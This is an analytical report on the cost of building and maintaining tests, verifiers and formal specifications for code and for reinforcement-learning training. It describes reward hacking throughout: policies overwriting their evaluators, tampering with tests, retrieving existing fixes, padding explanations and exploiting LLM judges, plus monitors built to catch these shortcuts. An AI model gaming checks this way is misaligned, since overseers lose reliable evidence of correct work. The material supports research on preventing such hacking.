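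The extended tests that Stroebl and colleagues used to judge correctness had flaws of this kind. On 28 MBPP+ tasks, every candidate that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it, mainly because a comparison function raised errors on very large numbers. The researchers noticed because it was suspicious for every model to fail, and they excluded those tasks. They excluded another 43 tasks across the two benchmarks because some candidates passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. A flaw that lets incorrect candidates pass is harder to notice, because their passes look the same as those of correct candidates.

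Brown and colleagues found similar problems in the test suites they used. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 percent of the tasks had "flaky" tests, which can give different verdicts on the same candidate. Two tasks involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a candidate that didn't impose an order passed on some runs and failed on others. Removing the tasks with flaky tests did not change the overall results much. In CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, they ran each suite on solutions labeled correct in the dataset. For 35 of 122 problems, the suite rejected at least one of these solutions. Some of those problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one.

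### What it takes to find out whether a suite is sound

The most thorough audits concern benchmarks, which are suites that many laboratories reuse to compare models. SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Lite comes, shows how a specification that took little work to obtain can take a lot of work to check. Each task comes from an issue that maintainers of an open-source Python project had already resolved, and uses the tests that accompanied the fix, so nobody had to write new ones. But the maintainers had written those tests to check one particular change, and the tests could reject other valid fixes for the same issue.

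OpenAI organized the first large repair in 2024. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. That is 5,097 reviews, or about ten for each problem kept. OpenAI does not give the cost. If each review took an hour and cost $100, checking the tests would have cost about $1,000 per retained problem, within the price range Barber and Denain heard for an entire training task.

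The repaired set still had many faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any issue they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the audited problems, or about 82. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the task did not specify. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention.

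One task asked for a change to Pylint, a tool that examines Python code. The task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Another task described one bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs. For tasks like these, *c* is close to zero for anyone working from the description alone, and generating more candidates mostly gives the model more chances to guess what the tests check.

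A model can also pass because it has seen the original fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's release notes that the tests required but the task description omitted. Passing such a test is better evidence of memory than of the ability to repair software.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 problems audited, which were selected because a strong model often failed them. If the auditors found every flaw in those 138 and the rest of the set were sound, about 16 percent of all 500 problems would be flawed. Selecting failures also makes false negatives much easier to find than false positives. When a task's tests accept wrong fixes, the model is likely to appear to solve it, and the audit would have left it out.

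As a model improves, a larger share of its failures come from errors in the test suite. Suppose the tests reject 10 percent of correct candidates and 95 percent of wrong ones. When a model is right 20 percent of the time, fewer than 3 percent of the rejections are mistakes. When it is right 95 percent of the time, two-thirds of the rejections are mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an extreme example. For three benchmarks built from public sources, experts examined 152 cases and attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grader and four to the models. A suite may therefore look adequate for years, until models improve enough that its errors account for most of the failures.

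OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second audit, which it described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found that 200 were broken, or 27.4 percent of all public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of all public tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent are broken.

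The two methods disagreed most about tests that check too little, which were the main problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1 percent according to the agent review. Such tests produce false positives, so the agent review, the cheaper method, was weakest on the errors that limit resampling. Neither method looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes a commenter who audited the full set independently and put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15 to 24 percent. These figures are all high for a suite that developers were using to compare leading models.

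The problem also occurs when experts write the specification. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, and its specification for each problem is an answer that a program can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, a corrected version appeared on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), 135 of the original 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed, which together make up 42 percent of the benchmark. The share was 43 percent in the three easier tiers and 38 percent in the fourth and hardest tier.

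Such audits are difficult because a reviewer often has to solve a problem to check its answer. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the harder ones take days. The FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro audits both used AI to decide where people should look, but people made the final decisions. OpenAI says stronger models now make flaws easier to find. Statistical screening can also direct experts to suspicious items, as in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025).

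### When one repair improves every later check

Reusing a test suite spreads the benefit of a repair as well as the harm of a flaw. Once somebody corrects a test, every later candidate for that task is judged more accurately with no further work. A thousand reviewers who all miss the same kind of error would each need retraining, whereas a shared suite needs only one correction.

A correction can sometimes improve old verdicts too. After the FrontierMath update, Epoch AI published new scores for a selection of notable models. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. A flaw that lowers every model's score by about the same amount has little effect on comparisons between models, but it matters more when someone wants to know whether a particular output is correct. A flaw that favors some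 models can also distort comparisons. In the results of Stroebl and colleagues, the original HumanEval tests favored weaker models.

Rerunning a benchmark after fixing its test suite is easier than recalling software. A company that has already shipped programs because they passed the faulty suite must find them, check them again and replace the bad ones. Fixing the suite also doesn't undo what a model has learned by training against the old tests.

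The number of tasks a repair helps also depends on which part of the specification was wrong. The faulty comparison function in MBPP+ affected many tasks, so replacing it could improve the verdicts on all of them. Renaming a function in the Pylint tests would help with only that task. Most of the flaws that the two SWE-bench audits found were also specific to one task, so repairing them adds to the per-task work of specification.

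The suite must also stay in use long enough to justify the work, since corrections don't help people who have moved to another benchmark. SWE-bench Verified served as a standard measure for about 18 months after its first repair, and many later evaluations benefited from the repair. After the second audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it instead of repairing it again, partly because models had seen the problems in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

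For a company that wants working programs, the value of repairing a test suite depends on how many programs it will deliver under the repaired suite. Suppose a $300 repair lowers *q* from 5 percent to 1 percent for a task where *p* is 0.2. The share of accepted programs that are wrong falls from about 17 percent to 4 percent. If each wrong program costs the company $1,000, the repair saves an average of $128 per delivered program, so it pays for itself if the company delivers at least three.

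## What happens when a model is trained against a fixed check

When people resample from a fixed model, the thousandth candidate is no more likely than the first to exploit a gap in the tests. During training, however, each score changes the policy that writes the next candidates, so a wrong answer that passes once becomes more likely to appear again. A false positive rate measured before training may therefore soon be out of date. Somebody then has to find and close the gap, so reward hacking adds to the work of maintaining a specification.

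### How a rare false positive becomes common

Suppose a policy answers a task correctly 4 percent of the time, gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts (a false positive) 1 percent of the time, and fails the check the rest of the time. A group of 64 rollouts then has a 47 percent chance of containing at least one false positive. If a group contains two correct answers and one false positive, DeepSeek's formula gives all three an advantage of about 4.5 and each of the 61 failures about −0.2. Training therefore reinforces the false positive as strongly as each correct answer, and the advantage is large because passes are rare.

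The updated policy then writes the next group of outputs. Suppose the false positive starts at 1 percent of outputs, and each round multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by 1.5 without favoring correct answers or false positives. After 10 rounds, the policy is correct 60 percent of the time and produces the false positive 15 percent of the time. After 20 rounds, the figures are about 80 and 20 percent.

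The false positive's share of accepted answers has stayed at 20 percent throughout, the same share that resampling from the original policy would give. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this case as a baseline, in which training acts as a filter on what the starting model already produced. The baseline describes the optimum of a common training objective that penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point.

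Actual training takes many small steps, and these do not preserve the ratio between accepted answers. For a policy with separate parameters for every prompt, Li and colleagues give this rule, where *a* and *b* are the probabilities of two accepted answers to a prompt and *V* is the pass rate on that prompt:

```
rate of change of log(a/b)  is proportional to  (a - b)(1 - V)
```

When a correct answer and a false positive (a wrong answer that passes the check) compete, training favors whichever is more common at the start. A correct answer that starts at 4 percent increases its lead over a false positive at 1 percent, but the false positive prevails if those probabilities are reversed. This suggests that hard tasks are the most vulnerable to false positives, because correct answers to them are rare at the start.

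Reward can therefore rise while accuracy falls. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let *A* be the share of answers the verifier accepts and *H* the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

```
share of all answers that are correct  =  A(1 - H)

this share falls when   A x (rate of increase of H)  >  (1 - H) x (rate of increase of A)
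```

If *A* rises from 50 to 60 percent while *H* rises from 20 to 40 percent, the share of correct answers falls from 40 to 36 percent, but the lab sees only the rise in *A*.

In simulations of a simple decision problem, Moya and colleagues found that the effect of training on correctness depended on the starting value of *H*. When *H* started at 10 percent, correctness improved during training. At 30 percent, it improved and then declined, and at 50 percent, it declined throughout. They explain this partly by a feedback loop. False positives contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so as that share grows, training pushes more strongly toward them.

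The researchers also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the end of the answer, and every prompt contained a wrong hint that would pass. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent of the answers were correct. The experiment shows that such a collapse is possible, but it is little evidence of how often to expect one, because the researchers put the shortcut in every prompt and had first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of examples that used the shortcut and examples that answered correctly.

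### Which verifier errors do the most damage

Many verifier errors are harmless or only slow training down. If the errors are random, a correct answer scores 1 minus the false negative rate on average, and a wrong answer scores the false positive rate. The difference between these averages is what the policy learns from:

```
strength of the signal  =  1 - false positive rate - false negative rate
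```

With error rates of 2 and 5 percent, the training signal is 93 percent as strong as a perfect verifier's. As long as the signal is positive, training should still move in the right direction, but more slowly.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. It describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which flipping the rewards on 40 percent of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from about 76 to 72 percent. A different model, however, collapsed when 30 percent were flipped.

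A policy can learn to trigger a checker's systematic errors. In another study from the survey, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. Accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean checker. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

Real test suites do not always produce this result. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study by Zhang in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out tests differed by only 0.20. The inflated reward did not make the policy worse at programming. A gap in a specification needs urgent repair mainly when the policy can find it and gets more reward from exploiting it than from doing the task.

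The number of tasks that share a gap also matters. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs, every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others, groups of problems shared one. The verifier's error rate was the same in every run.

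Before training, about 13 percent of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When the check accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced this to 2.5 percent, and the model reached 97 percent accuracy. When the check accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, an average of 16 percent of accepted answers were wrong after training, and accuracy was 84 percent. The problems share the model's weights, so an update that favors an answer on one problem also affects the others. Updates from the other problems then make that answer less likely if the check rejects it there, and more likely if the check accepts it.

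The ten runs varied widely. Their average was 16 percent, but their median was 11 percent, slightly below the starting level. With steps three times as large, the wrong answer took over in all ten runs. Training with very large steps amplified even wrong answers that only one problem's check accepted. Hacking was worse when problems shared a gap, at every learning rate at which training converged, but whether it rose or fell overall depended on the step size.

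A fault in a comparison function shared by a thousand tasks takes little work per task to repair, but it is also the kind that training is most likely to amplify. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to final accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. Li and colleagues recommend looking first for wrong answers that the verifier accepts and the model already gives on many prompts.

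### Training against an exact check and damaged copies of it

Researchers usually cannot measure how much they lose by using an imperfect verifier, because they have no perfect one to compare it with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where an exact check is possible. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model must state the decision and cite the features that caused it. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features matter in each case.

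The researchers trained models of about 4 billion parameters against the exact check and against seven kinds of damaged copy. In every run, the exact check also scored each rollout in the background. The table gives results from their main set of runs, in which the true score was 0.731 before training. Where a cell has two scores, each comes from a separate run.

| Check used in training | Its defect | True score after training |
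|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | One access rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | A language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
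| Recall only | Rewards relevant features and ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Accepts any list that settles the decision, however padded | 0.667, 0.639 |

Only the sufficiency and recall checks produced clear reward hacking. The policy padded its explanations with irrelevant features, in one case citing eight when three determined the decision. In the first sufficiency run, the check's score on held-out cases was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667.

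The outcome-only check failed differently, because every rollout soon contained the right decision and got the same reward. As a result, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates. Noise of 15 percent was harmful because each explanation involves ten features, so about 80 percent of rollouts had at least one scoring error.

The check with a missing rule did no measurable harm. Its scores were much too low, but it mostly ranked explanations in the right order, and training compares rollouts with one another. A lab might therefore be able to postpone some upkeep on a check used only for training. The same error could do harm in a check that accepts or rejects finished work, where the level of the score matters.

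Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure before training by measuring how often each check scored the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. The sufficiency check scored the worse explanation higher about 21 percent of the time, and the outcome-only check did no better than chance. A lab could do this audit once for a check used for many tasks, but it would need examples whose true quality is known, and in most fields these would come from expensive human judgment.

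These findings partly held up in ten further runs with the sufficiency check, across two models and several configurations. Hacking lowered the true score in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. The loss was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They trained no model larger than about 4 billion parameters, so the results do not establish how a much more capable policy would behave.

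### Reusing a test after seeing its results

Statisticians studied a related problem before language models made it urgent. A researcher who sees a model's score on a test set, changes the model and tests again is using the data adaptively, because earlier scores influence what is tested next. The researcher gradually fits the model to the test set, even if no training algorithm ever uses that data.

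Suppose a test set has *n* items and someone uses it to estimate the accuracy of *k* models. Ignoring constants, the largest error to expect in the estimates grows as follows:

```
all k models chosen in advance:              sqrt(log(k) / n)
each model chosen after seeing the scores:   sqrt(k / n)
```

The upper expression contains a logarithm because the chance of a large error falls exponentially with *n* and the square of the error. Testing *k* models makes a large error on at least one of them at most *k* times as likely, which a slight increase in the tolerance can offset. This argument fails when the choice of model depends on the items. With 10,000 items and 1,000 models, the upper expression is about 0.03 and the lower one, which is the worst case for naive reuse, is about 0.32.

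For example, someone who submits 1,000 sets of random guesses on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions will see scores close to 50 percent, with the best at about 51.6 percent. If that person then reverses every set that scored below 50 percent and answers each question by a majority vote of all the sets, the combined answers will score about 60 percent on this test but still only 50 percent on new questions. The score on this test rises because each set's score gives a little information about the correct answers, and the vote combines that information.

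*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a safer method for reusing a holdout set, which is data reserved for testing. The method compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise and deducts one from a budget.

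This recovers most of what adaptive use would otherwise lose. The number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the number that reveal overfitting, which use up the budget. We can therefore use the holdout for a great many questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites a related method by Blum and Hardt for machine learning competition leaderboards.

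Later results in image recognition were better than the worst case. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled images that researchers had reused for years. Models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. But the models that did best on the old tests generally did best on the new ones, and gains on the old tests corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been fitting the old test sets, later gains should have carried over poorly. Recht and colleagues instead attributed the lower scores to slightly harder images.

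That history is only weak reassurance about reinforcement learning. Researchers typically see one score for a whole model, but a training algorithm gets a score for every rollout and immediately adjusts the weights to raise it. The theory also covers only errors from a limited sample. If no test in a suite includes repeated numbers, adding noise to the scores or drawing more tests of the same kind will not reveal that the policy drops them.

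*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, suggests looking for such gaps by scoring each rollout with both the verifier used in training and a panel that the policy has never seen. A policy that has only learned to satisfy its own verifier should score well with that verifier and badly with the panel. The panel remains independent only while the lab keeps it out of training, so the lab cannot also spread the panel's cost over training rollouts.

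The alternative is to check some accepted rollouts individually. Moya and colleagues prove that this kind of extra information is necessary if nothing else is known about which answers are correct. The prompts, rollouts and rewards from a training run would look the same whether every accepted answer was correct or many were wrong, so no analysis of those records is guaranteed to distinguish the two cases. In their digit experiment, they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct each update. Final correctness was 95.2 percent, compared with 2.2 percent without audits and 97.2 percent with every accepted answer audited.

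Audits like these do not amortize, because each one covers a single answer. If an audit costs $2 and the verifier accepts 30 percent of rollouts, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones adds 15 cents per rollout, more than the 10-cent check in the earlier example. When the verifier accepts nearly everything, as it does late in a successful run, the audits add about 50 cents per rollout.

### The Qwen team's monitor

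*The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) provides the most direct evidence on upkeep in realistic training. The Qwen team trained Qwen-Turbo to fix issues in real software projects, using each project's tests as the reward. These tests check only the final state of the code, so they cannot detect whether the model worked out a fix or found one that somebody had already written.

Before training, the team had removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task did not need it, to close some shortcuts. When it reviewed the rollouts, it found that those with five classes of suspicious behavior, including tampering with tests and fitting code to visible tests, passed less often than rollouts in general. Only 4.3 percent of rollouts still retrieved an existing solution, but 72 percent of those passed, compared with 60 percent overall.

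The team then added a monitor that compared the record of each rollout with a list of patterns that indicate a shortcut. The record included the commands the model ran, its network use and the files it opened. A match lowered the reward. After each interval of training, a model reviewed a sample of recent rollouts, and the team added recurring new shortcuts to the list.

The next table compares training with and without the monitor on three benchmarks of software issues. A solution that passes the tests is "hacked" if it triggers the monitor and "clean" if it doesn't.

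| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Clean, monitor | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The ordinary pass rate, which counts both clean and hacked solutions, was 68.79 percent without the monitor and 61.09 percent with it. A lab that looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. Without the monitor, clean performance dropped sharply late in training even though the policy kept passing tests.

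These results come from one laboratory, and its own monitor defines what counts as clean. A shortcut missing from the pattern list counts as a clean solution, and training against the monitor rewards the policy for avoiding whatever the monitor can recognize. The 0.56 percent figure is therefore better evidence that the listed shortcuts disappeared than that all shortcuts did. The clean rate for the run without a monitor may also understate that model's ability, because a model that looked up a related change might have been able to fix the issue without it. Reviewers who had no part in designing the monitor could have measured both errors.

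### Does every fixed check eventually fail?

In the Qwen team's experiment, a fixed set of tests failed and a monitor that the team kept updating worked much better. This result is narrower than the team's general claim that no fixed reward function stays effective. The comparison does not include a monitor with a frozen pattern list, so it does not separate the benefit of monitoring from the benefit of updating. The team's reason for updating is plausible, since it found that a policy can discover shortcuts nobody anticipated, but the results do not measure how quickly a fixed list would have become useless.

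*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem as independent support. The theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavior. But a verifier does not have to decide every case, because it can require a proof with each program and reject any program without a valid one. The verifier will then reject some correct programs that lack proofs, but a more capable policy cannot exploit those rejections to get an incorrect program accepted.

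An exact check of this kind rules out one form of reward hacking. If the sorting postcondition is right and the proof checker is sound, a policy cannot earn reward for a function that drops repeated numbers, no matter how long it trains. In the experiments of Arunkumar and colleagues, the exact reward and the true score were the same, so the reward could not rise while the true score fell.

The guarantee covers only what the specification states. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks for the proof assistant Lean that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some formal statements were so empty that proving them meant nothing, and others were impossible to prove, flaws that can occur even when Lean's checker works perfectly.

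An exact check can also test too narrow a property. In a study by Helff and colleagues, models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples, and a program checked whether their answers assigned the right labels. The program made no mistakes about the labels, but on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

The computer system around the check is another weak point, because even a perfect specification gives no protection if the policy can alter the program that scores it. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which the policy could overwrite its evaluator, the hack rate reached 99.9 percent, and only 1.2 percent of attempts solved the task. But Khalifa and colleagues found hacking in only two of eight comparable runs that used reinforcement learning alone, so this outcome is not inevitable.

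Even an exact check that is never wrong stops being useful for training once every rollout passes it. Labs retire rubrics during training for the same reason. The Qwen team's claim covers this kind of failure as well as hacking. The remedy is a harder task with its own specification, so the cost falls under *f* rather than upkeep.

On this evidence, a fixed check is likely to fail when it has systematic false positives that the policy can learn to produce and that earn more reward than honest attempts. More capable policies can probably find more of these false positives. There isn't the same need to repair a check whose errors are random or beyond the policy's reach, or one that exactly tests a well-chosen property.

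### How many tasks one repair protects

Upkeep can also amortize across tasks, as it does for the Qwen monitor. The monitor's pattern list applies to every task in training, so when the team adds a pattern to detect retrieval of existing solutions, it protects thousands of tasks. In the cost formula, this work belongs to the shared upkeep *U*, not the per-task upkeep *u*.

In the earlier invented example, task-specific repairs averaged $60 per task. If finding and adding a monitoring pattern cost $3,000, that would be $3 per task across 1,000 tasks, so a lab could add 20 patterns for the same amount as the repairs. The team does not report how many patterns it added or what the reviews cost. The reviews must continue while the policy is training, so their cost is spread across tasks but rises with the length of the run.

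Gaia2, Meta's benchmark for agents that use smartphone applications, had a similar repair. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference solution, using exact rules for details such as which email the agent answered and a language model for the wording of messages. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy trained with the verifier as its reward learned to exploit the language model. In search tasks, which need only one final message, the policy wrote increasingly complex text with no useful content, and the language model accepted it.

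The researchers added a single task-independent check on message style. They report that it fixed the problem and prevented further reward hacking in later experiments. They don't give the rate of exploitation before or after the fix, and a policy trained for longer might have found another gap. Even so, the one check worked for all the search tasks, and the researchers didn't have to rewrite any of the tasks' reference solutions.

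Froger and colleagues also compared the verifier's verdicts with human labels on 450 attempts. The verdicts matched the labels 98 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the attempts the verifier accepted were correct. The researchers had collected these attempts by running various models on the benchmark, so the figures don't measure how the verifier would perform against a policy trained to satisfy it. *No Free Checker* argues more generally that accuracy measured on candidates not optimized against a verifier overstates the verifier's value for training.

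Specification writers can look for exploits before a policy finds them. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, did this for a benchmark of 69 programming tasks with 574 steps, each with its own verifier. They submitted work designed to pass dishonestly and added a check each time it succeeded. The attacks included tampering with the grader, memorizing expected outputs and passing off existing software as new. In one case, code that returned stored results appeared to run 194 times as fast as the original, while their honest solution ran 38 times as fast.

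Some of their defenses are general, such as running submitted code without permission to change its score. Others depend on the task. For example, when a task uses the public test suite of a programming language or other standard, they also grade submissions on altered tests whose answers a model cannot have memorized. Hardening a verifier this way replaces some later maintenance with work at the start, but it protects only against attacks they anticipate.

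Fixing a gap in the check may cost less than undoing what the model learned from it. A lab may have to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the training since then. At the $7.50 per rollout that Erdil and colleagues assumed, repeating 64 rollouts on each of 1,000 tasks would cost $480,000. A lab that discovers a shared exploit only at the end of such a run could lose far more in compute than it spends on the new check.

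## Formal specifications and conformance suites shared by many implementations

A company may need more than one program with the same behavior, for example to support two programming languages or to replace an old program without its users noticing. Developers can check every version against one specification, and the saving depends on how much of the specification work they must repeat for each new version.

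### One postcondition for every sorting program

The sorting postcondition from earlier has two clauses. For input *a* and output *b*, they are:

```
ordered:      b[i] <= b[i+1]         for every position i except the last
permutation:  count(x, a) = count(x, b)    for every number x
```

The same two-line specification of sorting, that the output is in order and contains exactly the input's elements, can be used to check insertion sort, merge sort and algorithms not yet invented. For plain numbers, each input has exactly one correct output, so any two programs that satisfy both requirements return the same list.

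Both clauses are necessary. Without the permutation clause, a program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Without the ordering clause, a program that returns its input unchanged passes.

Even together, the clauses leave out properties that most users want, such as speed. A program that tried every arrangement of the list until it found an ordered one would satisfy the postcondition. But 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 77 years.

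The postcondition also doesn't require stability, which matters when a program sorts records instead of plain numbers. Suppose a shop lists its orders by date and then sorts them by customer name. A stable sort keeps each customer's orders in date order, while an unstable one may not. If the ordering clause compares only names, both sorts pass. The shop could add a third clause to require stability, and some programs that used to pass would then fail.

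### Writing, validating and proving

Formally verifying a sorting program takes three kinds of work. The first is writing the specification, which is quick in this case. The second is validating it, which means checking that it expresses what its author meant. One way is to try it on programs known to be wrong, such as one that returns an empty list. The third is proving that the program meets the specification.

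Writing and validation happen once for all sorting programs, but each program needs its own proof, because a proof follows the structure of the program. A proof for insertion sort relies on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that after *i* passes the first *i* numbers are in order and the list still has its original contents. When *i* reaches the length of the list, the invariant implies the postcondition. Merge sort splits the list in half, so its proof assumes that both halves come back sorted and shows that merging them preserves order and contents. Neither proof is much help with the other program. For *m* programs, then:

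```
cost per program  =  (writing + validation)/m  +  proof
```

Changing a program also requires more proof work, even if the specification stays the same. If a model generates a thousand candidates and each needs a proof, that work belongs to *c*, the effort per check in the earlier formula. Running a proof checker takes little effort, but finding a proof for it to check may take a lot.

Random testing checks a program against a specification without a proof. QuickCheck, a Haskell testing library, takes a property such as the sorting postcondition, generates many inputs and checks the property on each. Its documentation suggests setting the time saved on testing against the time spent on the specification. The same property can be reused to test any sorting program and rerun after every change, although passing does not guarantee that a program sorts every list correctly.

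Automated proof reduces only the recurring cost. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote and verified security software, including cryptography and a messaging client, in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. An automatic prover proved 49,280 separate conditions, and Philipp estimates that the cost of human supervision was roughly 20 to 40 times lower than for comparable verification by hand.

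For most of this code, the agents proved only that it has no run-time errors, a general property largely unrelated to a program's purpose. They proved full functional correctness for selected components. The prover could not detect some defects, and resolving them took tests with known answers, trials with other software or human review.

### What the seL4 kernel cost

The best-documented costs for a large system come from seL4, a microkernel (the small operating-system core that has full control of the hardware). *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes an abstract specification of what the kernel does, a more detailed executable specification, and the kernel's C code. The paper proves that the executable specification conforms to the abstract one, and the C code to the executable one.

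| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Executable specification | 3 person-months |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |
| Proof that the executable specification meets the abstract one | 8 person-years |
| Proof that the C code meets the executable specification | 3 person-years |

The abstract specification took less than 2 percent of the 20.5 person-years spent on verification. It took far less time to write than the kernel, which supports Wayne's view that a specification need not be code. The executable specification fits Gonzalez's view better. It took only three months because the team translated it automatically from a Haskell prototype of the kernel, and that prototype had taken about two person-years to build.

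Four months understates the effort of getting the abstract specification right. While working on the proof between the two specifications, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract one and 200 to the executable one. About half of the changes concerned bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. This work was partly validation, but the published figures include it under proof, so the effort spent on validation alone is unknown.

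Later proofs validated the abstract specification more directly by showing that it has important security properties. Proving that the kernel protects data from unauthorized changes took 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues had already connected the C code to the abstract specification, so they could reason about the specification alone. They estimate that working from the C code would have taken about ten times as long. Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, and nearly half of that went into removing ambiguity from the specification and updating the earlier proofs to match.

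The seL4 proofs, like the sorting postcondition, don't cover speed. Sillitoe (2026) points out in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* that they guarantee what the kernel does but not that it does so on time, and systems with strict deadlines need a separate guarantee.

The tools, which took nine person-years, could be reused in other projects. Klein and colleagues expected that proving a similar new kernel correct with the same methods would take six person-years instead of twenty. If automation reduced that effort by a factor of 20, the low end of Philipp's range, the proof would take a little under four person-months, about as long as the abstract specification took. This is only an illustration, because Philipp's figure comes from different software and mostly weaker properties. But it suggests that writing and validating the specification could become the larger part of the effort.

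Two recent experiments tested language models on theorems from seL4. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combines a model with existing proof tools and proves up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in its benchmark. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports proving 51.67 percent of 660 theorems, compared with 27.06 percent for earlier attempts. In both experiments, people had already decided what to prove. The unproved theorems may be the hardest, so proving three-quarters of the theorems could save less than three-quarters of the work.

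Keeping the proofs valid as the kernel changed was sometimes expensive. Klein and colleagues give these examples:

| Change | Work to implement it | Work to verify the kernel again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| New call that combines existing calls | 1 day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
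| Single-use permissions for replying to messages | Not given, but under 5 percent of the code | About 1 person-year |

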